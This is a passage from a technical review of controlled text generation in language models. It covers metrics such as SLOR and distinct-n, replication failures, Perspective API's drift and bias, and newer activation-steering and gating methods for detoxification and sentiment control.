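where $p_M(S)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the text and $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ without any context. Higher scores are better. Perplexity penalizes every rare word, even in a place where it fits perfectly, and SLOR is meant to correct for that.

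If "the" makes up one word in 20 and has a probability of 1/2 at some point in a text, it contributes $\ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.3$. If "xylophone" makes up one word in a million and has a probability of 1/1,000 after a sentence about percussion, it contributes $\ln 1{,}000 = 6.9$, because the context made it a thousand times more likely than usual. By perplexity, "xylophone" would count as 500 times harder to predict than "the".

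The published SLOR scores are oddly high, though. A probability can't exceed 1, so $\ln p_M$ is at most zero, and a text's SLOR can't exceed the average of $-\ln p(t)$ over its tokens. BOLT's score of 13.2 would therefore require a typical token to occur less than once in half a million. Ordinary text is full of words like "the" and "of", so the program can't have subtracted ordinary word frequencies. Lorandi and Belz took the values of $p(t)$ from the language models (GPT-2 XL and BLOOM), and the probability a model assigns to a token with nothing before it may be a very poor estimate of how common the token is.

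The correction hardly matters for the seven specialized systems. For each of them, SLOR is roughly 16 minus the logarithm of perplexity (the sum of the two is between 15.5 and 16.3). Lorandi and Belz report a correlation of −0.98 between the two measures when the chat models are left out.

The chat models behave differently. Falcon, given only an instruction, has an average perplexity of 1,911 but a SLOR of 12.7, which would correspond to a perplexity of about 30 in any of the specialized systems. Lorandi and Belz conclude that SLOR corrects perplexity's bias against unusual but fluent text. The way the scores are averaged may matter more. A few broken outputs can dominate an average of perplexities, but they barely affect SLOR because it averages logarithms.

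### Why DExperts scored 50%

Liu and colleagues reported about 95% control for DExperts on the neutral openings, averaged over both directions. In the re-run, DExperts scored 50.53% on the same prompts. Different classifiers can't explain the gap. One of the three used in the re-run is a DistilBERT trained on SST-2, the same kind Liu and colleagues used, according to Kumar and colleagues, and it gives DExperts 50.5%.

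A system that ignores the requested sentiment scores 50%. If 60% of its texts are positive whatever the target, it succeeds 60% of the time when the target is positive and 40% of the time when the target is negative, for an average of 50%. The average is the same for any other share of positive texts, so the prompts don't affect it.

Lorandi and Belz say they used the settings from the original papers, but their appendix lists α = 0.0 for DExperts, where Liu and colleagues used ±3.2. At α = 0, DExperts is unsteered GPT-2 Large, which would produce this result. But the appendix could contain a typo, and a program that steered toward positive text for both target sentiments would also average about 50%. Lorandi and Belz don't discuss the setting. They say scores are generally lower because shared test conditions remove biases that had favored the original systems, but this seems unlikely to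 explain a fall from 95% to chance. Until someone repeats the run at ±3.2, the result can't be used to judge how well DExperts works.

A second system shows the same pattern. Multi CTG had to write texts with one of two sentiments and one of four topics. It got the sentiment right in 50.1% of texts, the topic in 24.9% and both in 12.5%, almost exactly the 50%, 25% and 12.5% expected from guessing.

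The re-run may also have tested CAT-PAW without its main idea, the position-dependent control strength that distinguishes it from PPLM. The appendix lists a setting called "activate alter scale" as false, and that setting may be what turns this feature on.

### What control cost in fluency and variety

Every system ran at a single strength, and the tables have no row for unsteered text, so the study can't trace how quality falls as control rises. It can only compare systems:

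| System | Length limit | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | Perplexity | SLOR | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 50 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 74.6 | 12.0 | 0.35 |
| DisCup | 20 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 117.5 | 11.4 | 0.50 |
| GeDi | 100 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 98.9 | 11.5 | 2.84 |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 100 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 46.8 | 12.9 | 1.91 |
| PPLM | 50 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 29.9 | 12.9 | 37.42 |
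| BOLT | 50 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 17.0 | 13.2 | 22.80 |
| CAT-PAW | 50 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 128.8 | 10.7 | 14.69 |
| DExperts | 20 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 64.9 | 11.9 | 0.19 |

The Dist-1 scores are far below the usual 0.5 or 0.6 because each is computed over a large pool of texts. Longer texts also lower the score. Five thousand texts of 20 words contain 100,000 words, so a Dist-1 of 0.13 means about 13,000 different words. At 100 words per text, the same score would require 65,000. DExperts' lead in Dist-1 is therefore partly due to its limit of 20 tokens.

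GeDi's high scores are more striking because its texts could be five times as long. It ran with ω = 30 and a repetition penalty of 1.2, the combination that had produced varied but clumsy text in earlier tests. Its SLOR is again among the lowest. Llama, which had the same length limit but no repetition penalty, produced more fluent and much less varied text.

If the DExperts run was unsteered, it can serve as the missing baseline for one system, DisCup, which used the same model (GPT-2 Large), prompts and length limit. DisCup's steering would then have raised control from 50% to 92%, but also raised perplexity from 65 to 118 and lowered Dist-1 by more than a quarter, while Dist-3 barely changed. This estimate is rough because the two programs may sample differently.

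The times should also be compared with care. GeDi took 15 times as long per text as DExperts, but only three times as long per token if each generated its maximum number of tokens, and GeDi was steering the larger GPT-2 XL. PPLM was slow by either measure. Llama was faster than GeDi but needed about 138 gigabytes of memory, compared with 9.4 for GeDi and 1.5 for PPLM.

### Old scores against new ones

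For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could set their own control scores beside the original ones:

| System and prompts | Attribute | Original | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, stock openings | sentiment | 99.7% | 91.59% |
| BOLT, stock openings | sentiment | 80.12% | 64.92% |
| PPLM, stock openings | sentiment | 78.8% | 82.22% |
| CAT-PAW, stock openings | sentiment | 52.08% | 65.24% |
| DisCup, neutral openings | sentiment | 94.31% | 92.18% |
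| DExperts, neutral openings | sentiment | 95.4% | 50.53% |
| Prior CTG, stock openings | topic | 97.8% | 89.68% |
| CAT-PAW, stock openings | topic | 49.09% | 76.51% |

Five of the eight scores fell and three rose. The correlation between the old and new scores is only 0.31, which Lorandi and Belz take as a sign that published claims may substantially misrepresent what systems can do.

The correlation is weak largely because of the one suspicious run, DExperts, and rises to about 0.74 without it. Seven pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that published scores carry some information about which systems control text well. CAT-PAW's rise may not reflect a real disagreement either, because Gu and colleagues averaged many of their results over all control strengths, including very weak ones.

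The smaller drops are more instructive. Prior CTG lost 8 points on both attributes and BOLT lost 15, on familiar prompts and with the developers' own settings. The most obvious difference from the original tests is the classifier. Both drops are larger than many of the leads that papers in this field report over rival systems.

### Numbers copied from table to table

Re-running old systems is slow, so researchers often copy the published scores instead. *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced CriticControl, which resembles FUDGE but trains its predictor by reinforcement learning on the base model's own texts. The paper's detoxification table gives GeDi a toxicity probability of 0.217, a perplexity of 60.03 and Dist scores of 0.62, 0.84 and 0.83. The same five numbers appear in Liu and colleagues' 2021 table and in Kumar and colleagues'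 MuCoLa table.

Liu and colleagues had reported no grammaticality, so each later paper added its own:

| System | Kumar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 88.3% | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 retrained on non-toxic text | 91.2% | 0.71 |
| GeDi | 85.5% | 0.79 |
| DExperts | 89.8% (small) | 0.76 (large) |

The two columns rank the systems in almost opposite order. The retrained GPT-2 drops from most grammatical to least, while GeDi moves from last place, below DExperts, to second place, above it. Both papers used a classifier trained on CoLA. Averaging its probabilities instead of counting its labels could lower all the scores but would not obviously reorder them. Neither paper explains how it obtained grammar scores for the copied systems.

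One row seems to combine results from different sets of texts. Kim and colleagues list unsteered GPT-2 with the usual toxicity probability of 0.520 and the usual Dist scores, but with a perplexity of 11.31 instead of 25.45. CriticControl's own perplexity of 17.02 is well above 11.31 but well below 25.45. CriticControl sampled from the 10 most likely tokens, and a new GPT-2 run with that setting might well have a perplexity near 11, but it would be unlikely to produce the same Dist scores to the second decimal.

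Their sentiment table is similarly odd. It gives PPLM a perplexity of 142.11 on movie-review prompts, exactly the figure Liu and colleagues had published for PPLM on web prompts with a different base model.

The source of the detoxification baseline numbers is unclear. Kim and colleagues credit them to DExperts in the text and to FUDGE in the caption, but Yang and Klein's FUDGE paper did not test detoxification.

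The number of texts may also differ between rows. Kim and colleagues write that they evaluated 10,000 generated sentences for 10,000 prompts, whereas the copied scores are based on 25 texts per prompt. If CriticControl generated only one text per prompt, its toxicity probability of 0.081 isn't comparable with the other scores, and it isn't low either, because unsteered GPT-2 could score as little as 0.029 with one text per prompt. But they may have counted prompts instead of texts, as they seem to do for sentiment.

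### Asking the model instead

The simplest way to get positive text from a chat model is to ask for it. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, compared this with four decoding methods. They used three small model families, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. For each task they took 50 prompts, generated one text per method, and had three crowdworkers rate every text from 1 to 10. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

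| Source of text | Non-toxic | Fluency | Positive | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the first author | 7.92 | 7.54 | 8.04 | 7.48 |
| Base model, unsteered | 6.48 | 7.49 | 7.26 | 7.60 |
| Base model with FUDGE | 7.38 | 7.68 | 7.63 | 7.25 |
| Base model with NeuroLogic | 7.42 | 7.33 | 7.57 | 7.16 |
| Base model with DExperts | 7.22 | 7.15 | 7.39 | 6.84 |
| Instruction-tuned model with FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.61 | 7.49 | 7.10 |
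| Instruction-tuned model, asked directly | 7.86 | 7.66 | 8.11 | 7.44 |

The plain instruction gave better control than every decoding method and came close to the human texts. It also reduced fluency less on the sentiment task, where FUDGE, NeuroLogic and DExperts all lowered the fluency ratings. The other two families showed the same advantage in control.

The request to avoid toxicity seems to have made the difference, rather than the instruction-tuned model being milder to begin with. When Ashok and Póczos generated several texts with the same model without mentioning toxicity in the prompt, and kept the one a classifier preferred, the result scored only 6.56.

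Fifty texts per method is a small sample, and the gaps are about as large as the listed standard deviations. With only one text per prompt, the experiment can't show whether the prompted model would write much the same thing if sampled 25 times.

Lorandi and Belz drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their re-run, that specialized systems consistently outperform general-purpose models. Their sentiment results don't support this. Llama with a plain instruction scored within 2 points of first place and well above PPLM, BOLT and CAT-PAW. Llama did worse with two examples added to the prompt, and they don't establish why.

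Topic control fits their conclusion better, with GeDi and Prior CTG at 84% and Llama at 56%. Some of that gap may come from the labels. The classifiers learned their four topics from AG News, a collection of news articles in which "World" means international news. A chat model asked only for a text with a "World" topic has to infer that meaning, whereas a system trained on such articles has already learned it.

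Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, and today's chat models follow instructions far more reliably. But prompting still requires a model trained to follow instructions, and it has no numerical setting like α or ε that a user can raise by a known amount.

### A toxicity scorer that changed without notice

All the classic detoxification results depend on Perspective API, whose scores have changed over time. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, retrained the underlying model several times without version numbers that researchers could cite. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) rescored old texts and usually found lower toxicity than before. Rescoring the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a large public benchmark, changed their ranking.

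*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10,000 prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* moved from toxic to non-toxic in that rescoring and only 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A change of this size could explain why Weng and colleagues' score for unsteered GPT-2 Large was only half the usual one.

Copying baseline scores from older papers makes this worse, because a new system scored today gets an unearned advantage over systems scored in 2021. Kumar and colleagues' table could contain a small example, since its DExperts row matches the 2021 results while its MuCoLa row was new in 2022. If Perspective's scores fell in between, part of MuCoLa's lead (0.088 against 0.118) comes from the change in scoring.

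The scores are also hard to interpret because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, Jigsaw normalized them on a set of comments that was half toxic. Suppose a score equals the probability that a text in such a set is toxic. In a collection where only 3% of texts are toxic, the same evidence implies a 3% probability at a score of 0.5, the usual threshold, and about 22% at 0.9.

Scoring each prompt by the most toxic of its 25 texts amplifies the scorer's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, a model that never produced toxic text would still appear to do so on 22% of prompts, which is GeDi's published score. DExperts and MuCoLa scored lower, so the error rate on their texts must be below 1%, but false alarms could still explain some of the difference between the best systems.

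Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service for Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, but the archive can't be used to score a new system's output. After that date, any new comparison will have to run the old systems again or rescore their saved texts with another classifier.

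### Harmless text that counts as toxic

Perspective's errors affect some groups more than others. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues, who surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service, report that it flags African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often and misses much of the politely worded hatred directed at minorities. A Hindi insult scored 0.10 for toxicity, while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

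Such errors matter most when developers use the scores to decide what a model learns. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that filtering training text this way disproportionately removes minority speech. They argue that the resulting models process these communities' speech less well. If Perspective then also scores the model's output, the loss looks like an improvement. Liu and colleagues used Perspective for both steps with the retrained GPT-2 in the detoxification tables, training it on the 2% of web documents that Perspective rated least toxic and then scoring its output with Perspective.

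DExperts is a less direct case. Hartmann and colleagues list it among the methods trained on Perspective's scores, but Liu and colleagues trained it on comments that human annotators had labeled. Those comments came from a competition run by Jigsaw, and MuCoLa and CriticControl were trained on the same collection. None of the three systems used Perspective to generate text, but their standard for toxicity shares a source with Perspective's.

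Steering can therefore reproduce the bias without any filtering. If annotators marked comments that mention gay people as toxic more often than other comments, an anti-expert will give "gay" a higher probability than the expert does, and DExperts will avoid the word in harmless sentences too. The toxicity score would improve, and perplexity and Dist-n would hardly change, since text that never mentions a minority can be fluent and varied. A more revealing test would measure how much steering lowers the probability of harmless sentences written by or about different groups.

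## Steering internal activations, and steering only some tokens

Much of the newer work on inference-time control changes a model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. Unlike PPLM, which calculates a new adjustment for every token, activation steering uses a direction calculated once, in advance, so it adds almost no computation during generation. Researchers have now turned to studying which tokens need steering.

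### Adding a direction to the hidden state

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, it represents the token and its context as a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, uses 2,304 numbers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to this list at one layer:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha\, v$$

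Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, $v$ is a vector of length 1 that represents the attribute, and α is the control strength. If $v$ points toward toxic text, a negative α steers away from it. For example, in two dimensions, a hidden state of (3, 4), a toxic direction of (1, 0) and α = −2 give (1, 4).

The remaining layers compute the next-token probabilities from the altered hidden state. A large change can produce hidden states unlike any that occurred in training, and the text then deteriorates.

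### Finding the direction with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that learns to break hidden states into simpler parts. Its encoder turns a hidden state into scores for thousands of features, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the hidden state by multiplying each active feature's fixed direction by its score and adding the results. Because so few features are active at once, many features correspond to a single recognizable concept.

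Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, used public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To find a toxic direction, they ran 200 very toxic and 200 harmless texts through the model and compared the average score of each feature $i$:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i(\text{toxic}) - \bar{f}_i(\text{harmless})$$

They took the ten features with the largest differences, added their decoder directions and scaled the sum to length 1. They built directions for fear and sadness the same way. They hoped a direction built from a few selected features would disturb unrelated properties of the text less than a plain difference between average hidden states would, but they did not test this. Every method in their comparison used the same direction.

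### Two gates with the same budget

Many tokens already fit the target, so steering them adds little control but still disturbs the hidden state. Eshraghi and colleagues therefore multiply the added vector by a gate $m_t$, which is 1 for steered tokens and 0 for the rest. The budget is the share of tokens steered.

Their simpler gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how far each token's hidden state already lies in the wanted direction and steers the token if that distance is below a threshold.

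Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) also takes the preceding tokens into account. It expresses alignment as $\hat{s}_t$, the number of standard deviations above or below its usual value, and compares it with a goal of 0.75. The shortfall and its running average are

$$e_t = 0.75 - \hat{s}_t, \qquad \bar{e}_t = 0.8\,\bar{e}_{t-1} + 0.2\,e_t$$

and the token is steered with probability

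$$p_t = p_0 + 1.0\,e_t + 0.2\,\bar{e}_t,$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose $p_0$ is −0.4 and a token has average alignment, so its shortfall is 0.75. If the preceding tokens fell equally short, the probability is −0.4 + 0.75 + 0.15 = 50%. If their running average was zero, it is −0.4 + 0.75 + 0.03 = 38%. A lasting drift away from the target therefore attracts more steering than a brief dip, though the current token matters much more than the history.

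This kind of feedback can overshoot. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the loop is stable in a simplified linear model. In that model, a share $\varphi$ of the alignment carries over from one token to the next, and steering a token raises the next one's alignment by $g$. With their settings, the condition for stability reduces to $g \le \varphi$. The proof doesn't cover the language model itself, which may not respond linearly to steering.

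To compare gates fairly, they tuned each one on prompts outside the test set until it steered the intended share of tokens. On the test prompts for toxicity, fear and sadness, the actual shares were within 4 percentage points of the target. The baseline gates included one that chose tokens at random and two that chose tokens where the model was uncertain about the next word.

### Less damage to ordinary answers

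Eshraghi and colleagues tested text quality on 200 instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to an assistant. They steered away from toxicity and asked two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether the steered response was better than the unsteered one. These are the results for Gemma, where distinct-2 is their name for Dist-2:

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Preferred by GPT-5 mini | Preferred by Claude |
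|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.91 | | |
| All | 41.2 | 0.68 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| Random, 20% | 25.6 | 0.88 | 51.0% | 53.2% |
| Random, 50% | 30.2 | 0.81 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| Random, 80% | 39.9 | 0.70 | 43.5% | 48.5% |
| CFP, 20% | 23.1 | 0.90 | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| CFP, 50% | 24.5 | 0.89 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| CFP, 80% | 27.8 | 0.86 | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| CLABS, 20% | 22.8 | 0.91 | 52.5% | 56.4% |
| CLABS, 50% | 23.9 | 0.90 | 56.2% | 55.6% |
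| CLABS, 80% | 26.5 | 0.88 | 51.0% | 52.6% |

Steering every token nearly doubles perplexity and makes the text much more repetitive. Distinct-2 falls from 0.91 to 0.68, which in a 256-token response, the maximum length here, means about 82 repeated word pairs instead of about 23. Steering a random 80% of tokens increases perplexity and repetition almost as much, while CLABS at 80% increases them far less. The pattern is the same for Llama, where steering every token raises perplexity from 21.4 to 36.9 and lowers distinct-2 from 0.92 to 0.71, compared with 24.6 and 0.88 for CLABS at 80%.

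The 80% label may be misleading, however, because Eshraghi and colleagues tuned the gates on prompts for the steering task and apparently kept the same settings for AlpacaEval. Many tokens lean toward toxicity after an abusive prompt, but few do in a recipe or a business letter. CFP and CLABS would then steer far fewer than 80% of the tokens, while the random gate would still steer 80%. The published rates cover only the steering prompts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

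It probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. For fear, the researchers tuned the gates on neutral prompts, which should resemble ordinary instructions more closely. At 80%, CLABS still had a perplexity of 29.8 and a distinct-2 of 0.83 on AlpacaEval, compared with 44.8 and 0.66 for random steering.

### How much control the gates keep

With a moderate budget of about half the tokens, CLABS kept 89–92% of the shift toward fear or sadness from steering every token. At the smallest budgets, both gates achieved two to three times the shift of the random and uncertainty-based gates. Eshraghi and colleagues don't report this percentage for toxicity, so we don't know how much of the detoxification was kept alongside the good scores in the table above.

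A smaller experiment did measure control and quality on the same toxic prompts. Gemma wrote up to 64 tokens per prompt, with half the tokens steered:

| Gate | Reduction in toxicity score | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | | 8.4 | 0.95 |
| Constant probability | 0.12 | 9.8 | 0.94 |
| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 | 0.93 |
| Current token only | 0.21 | 8.9 | 0.95 |
| CLABS | 0.24 | 8.6 | 0.94 |

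Choosing tokens by alignment instead of at random doubled the reduction in toxicity and almost eliminated the rise in perplexity. Most of the gain came from looking at the current token. Adding the running average increased the reduction by only 0.03, with standard deviations of 0.02 on both figures.

Diversity hardly changed with any gate, including the random one. On AlpacaEval, by contrast, randomly steering half the tokens lowered distinct-2 from 0.91 to 0.81. The AlpacaEval responses could be four times as long, which leaves more room for repetition.

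These distinct-2 scores almost certainly measure repetition within single responses. If the researchers had pooled 200 responses of up to 256 tokens, common pairs such as "of the" would have recurred across responses and pushed the score well below 0.91. The experiment therefore shows that gating prevents repetitive text within a response, but it does not test whether the model would write 25 different continuations of the same prompt.

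### Steering only when toxicity is likely

A fixed budget suits a fair comparison, but an application that has to avoid abuse doesn't need to steer a set share of its tokens. Kim and Cho (2023), in *GTA*, had earlier proposed a gate that opens only when a toxicity classifier finds the text, including the candidate token, likely to be toxic. Gated toxicity avoidance works with any method that adjusts token probabilities:

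$$P_{\text{gated}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; d(x_{\le t})^{\,g(x_{\le t})}$$

Here $d$ is the steering factor from a system such as GeDi or DExperts. The gate $g$ is 1 if the classifier's toxicity probability exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. When $g$ is 0, the factor becomes 1, which leaves the base model's probability unchanged.

Kim and Cho's motive was the damage that ungated systems did to harmless text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to write about given sentiments, emotions and news topics, and found that only 1.85% of its texts were toxic. All three systems they tested reduced this share, but two of them made the other texts much worse:

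| System, without the gate | Toxic texts | On topic | Grammar score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, unsteered | 1.85% | 71.67% | 84.57 | 7.89 |
| PPLM | 0.58% | 65.86% | 43.86 | 30.04 |
| GeDi | 0.03% | 68.21% | 84.97 | 7.89 |
| DExperts | 0.05% | 62.93% | 41.54 | 43.9 |

DExperts' grammar score fell by half, yet the method detoxified fewer than 2% of texts. This result is much worse than in Liu and colleagues' tests, even though Kim and Cho set α no higher than 1.0. Part of the reason may be that the base model was fine-tuned on topical texts that the expert and anti-expert had not learned from. GeDi's text stayed grammatical here, unlike in several earlier comparisons.

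Kim and Cho attribute the loss of topic to the labels used in training. A system trained on whole comments marked as toxic also learns to avoid words that often appear in them, so it lowers the probability of "bad" as well as of insults. This is a particular problem for text meant to express anger.

With the gate, they report that toxicity falls by about the same amount and the base model keeps its performance. This is plausible, because a text that never opens the gate is an ordinary sample from the base model. They measured topic, grammar and perplexity but not diversity. The same reasoning suggests that the gate should preserve diversity too, as long as the classifier produces few false positives.

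CFP's test multiplies two vectors once per token, which takes less computation than Kim and Cho's gate, which needs a full classifier. But unless its threshold is low enough, CFP steers the tokens with the lowest alignment even if none of them would lead to anything toxic.

### NeuroSteer and the price of the last percentage point

NeuroSteer has no gate. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Black Box to Controller*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small and looked for features that are active more often in positive movie reviews than in negative ones. Their system adds a weighted combination of these features' directions to the hidden state. Turning up α made the text more positive, but at a steep cost in perplexity:

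| Setting | Positive, neutral prompts | Positive, negative prompts | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 50.02% | 0.00% | 29.28 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| α = 0.1 | 72.14% | 35.50% | 27.34 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| α = 0.6 | 98.03% | 98.38% | 33.77 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| α = 1.5 | 98.88% | 99.00% | 85.79 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| α = 2.1 | 99.20% | 99.19% | 125.80 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

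The setting behind the result that Chen and colleagues highlight, 99.19% positivity on negative prompts, is a poor choice. Raising α from 0.6 to 2.1 gains less than one percentage point of positivity and nearly quadruples perplexity. Dist-1 falls from 0.67 to 0.56, while Dist-3 barely changes, so the text uses fewer different words and combines them in less predictable ways. In one of the paper's examples, with α at about 2, the prompt "I want to know" continues with "how successful I can do something better".

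At α = 0.6, NeuroSteer appears to beat every older system by a wide margin, including DExperts (36.42% on negative prompts). But the table has no result for unsteered GPT-2 Small. Its unsteered row matches the figures Liu and colleagues published for GPT-2 Large, which is more than six times the size. Differences in prompts and sampling could also affect the results, so the comparison between values of α is more reliable than the comparison with other systems.

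The detoxification results have the same problem. Chen and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 0.008, a perplexity of 11.56 and Dist scores of 0.69, 0.84 and 0.85. They warn that the compared systems used base models of different sizes, so the table isn't a controlled test of the steering methods. They also label the unsteered row as the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, although its numbers are again those of GPT-2 Large.

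A low toxicity probability and a high Dist-1 could mean that fewer than the usual 25 texts were generated per prompt, which would improve both scores. But that wouldn't explain why perplexity is less than half that of the unsteered row, which suggests the sampling also differed.

Chen and colleagues also steered Gemma 2 2B. On negative prompts, its share of positive continuations rose from 40.98% to 74.10%, while perplexity fell slightly, from 16.22 to 14.73. They report no diversity scores for Gemma, so the lower perplexity could have come from more repetitive text.

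### Steering several layers at once

The effect of steering one layer may fade as later layers process the hidden state. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) therefore steers up to four layers of Gemma and five of Llama. It looks for features in successive layers that are active on the same inputs and have similar directions, so that the changes at each layer reinforce one another.

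The comparison covered nine methods, with 100 test prompts per task. On toxicity prompts with Gemma, CircuitSteer lowered the toxicity score by 0.113 at a normalized perplexity of 1.32, where 1 appears to stand for unsteered text. An older method, Inference-Time Intervention, did slightly better, lowering toxicity by 0.119 at a perplexity of 1.12. However, only CircuitSteer had an acceptable setting for all four tasks on both models.

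The result depends on what perplexity counts as acceptable. Saadatinia and colleagues accepted any normalized perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5, so a method could qualify with text that is far too predictable. On the toxicity prompts with Llama, CircuitSteer's normalized perplexity was 0.51, about half that of unsteered text. The study's main comparison has no diversity score to distinguish clean sentences from repeated text.

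### Planning the text before writing it

STAR-LDM intervenes before the model writes any of the continuation. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) combines GPT-2 Large with a diffusion model, which turns random noise in many small steps into a vector of 768 numbers that summarizes the meaning of the text to come. During these steps, a small classifier pushes the vector toward the wanted attribute. The language model then writes a continuation that fits the vector. A guidance scale $s$ sets the strength of the control.

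STAR-LDM had lower perplexity than DExperts at a given level of negative sentiment or toxicity, in a comparison that used 1,000 neutral prompts per task and 10 steered continuations of each prompt. At $s = 2$, STAR-LDM's positive sentiment score was above 0.95 with little loss of fluency.

The STAR-LDM evaluation also measured diversity, as the number of different three-word sequences among the 10 continuations of a prompt. This comes closer than most recent evaluations to measuring whether a steered model still produces varied text. STAR-LDM's output was more diverse than that of DExperts at comparable control. Even with strong steering away from toxicity ($s = 5$), its diversity was similar to that of its base model.

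But STAR-LDM's advantage may come partly from its training, because Lovelace and colleagues trained the whole 956-million-parameter system on about 16 billion tokens of newer web text. Even without attribute steering, it scored higher than GPT-2 Large on a measure of lexical diversity (about 45 against 42). Applying DExperts to a GPT-2 Large trained on the same text would show how much of the advantage comes from planning.

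### Adjusting the prompt's embeddings

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, leave both the activations and the output probabilities alone. Their method, TIDE, changes the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. It adds small random changes $U_i$ to the embeddings $X$, generates a continuation for each and has Perspective API score it. From the scores $\Phi$ it estimates which direction increases toxicity:

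$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\; U_i$$

Here μ is the size of the changes and $N$ is 8 or 16. The program takes a step in the opposite direction and repeats until the score drops below 0.5, usually after one to three steps. The altered embeddings stay so close to the originals that they still decode to the same words.

On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, TIDE lowered GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity from 0.591 to 0.156 and raised perplexity from 4.13 to 5.53. These figures come from three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. DExperts lowered toxicity only to 0.527, probably because such a low temperature leaves almost no alternative tokens to reweight. RAD, which adjusts token probabilities with a learned reward model, lowered it to 0.209 at nearly the same perplexity as TIDE.

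TIDE has an advantage in this test because it optimizes the same Perspective score that the evaluation uses. With a different toxicity classifier, its lead over RAD on GPT-2 Large shrank, with TIDE scoring 0.114 and RAD 0.121. On Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the lead remained large (0.091 against 0.237).

TIDE's loss of fluency became clear with more varied sampling. At a temperature of 1.0 with 25 continuations per prompt, TIDE removed every text that Perspective scored as toxic, but GPT-2 Large's perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98. Qwen3-4B's perplexity rose only from 7.59 to 7.87.

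Saglam and Kalogerias did not measure diversity, nor did they compare TIDE with resampling until a text scores below 0.5. TIDE took 4.4 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.6 for RAD, so there would be time to resample several times.

### A better curve, flattest for detoxification

The gates give a better trade-off than steering every token at the same strength, but they don't eliminate it. As CLABS's budget grows from 20% to 80% of tokens, Gemma's perplexity on ordinary instructions rises from 22.8 to 26.5 and distinct-2 falls from 0.91 to 0.88.

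It is also unclear whether a gate works better than steering every token less strongly. Eshraghi and colleagues used one α for each task, the largest that had seemed to preserve fluency, and never tried steering every token with a smaller one. In NeuroSteer's sweep, lowering α from 2.1 to 0.6 removed most of the excess perplexity and reduced control by less than a percentage point. A similar reduction in α might have prevented much of the fluency loss in Gemma when every token was steered.

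The target matters at least as much as the method. Ordinary answers are seldom toxic, so a good gate has little to change, and the judges liked the gated responses at least as much as the unsteered ones. Fear, however, has to be added to text that would not otherwise contain it. With CLABS, GPT-5 mini preferred the fearful responses to the unsteered ones 48.7% of the time at a 20% budget, 44.6% at 50% and 40.8% at 80%. Perplexity rose from 23.6 to 29.8 over the same range, and distinct-2 fell from 0.89 to 0.83. This fits the earlier calculation that steering must move further from the base model when fewer of the base model's texts already pass.

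These scores may also miss some similarities between responses. For the prompt "Let's be friends!!", steering every token toward fear led Gemma to write about ghosts and dying alone. The responses from the gated versions are calmer and more coherent, but those from CFP and CLABS both begin with "I'm not a big fan of the word 'fear,'". At a temperature of 0.1, such repetition is likely with or without steering.
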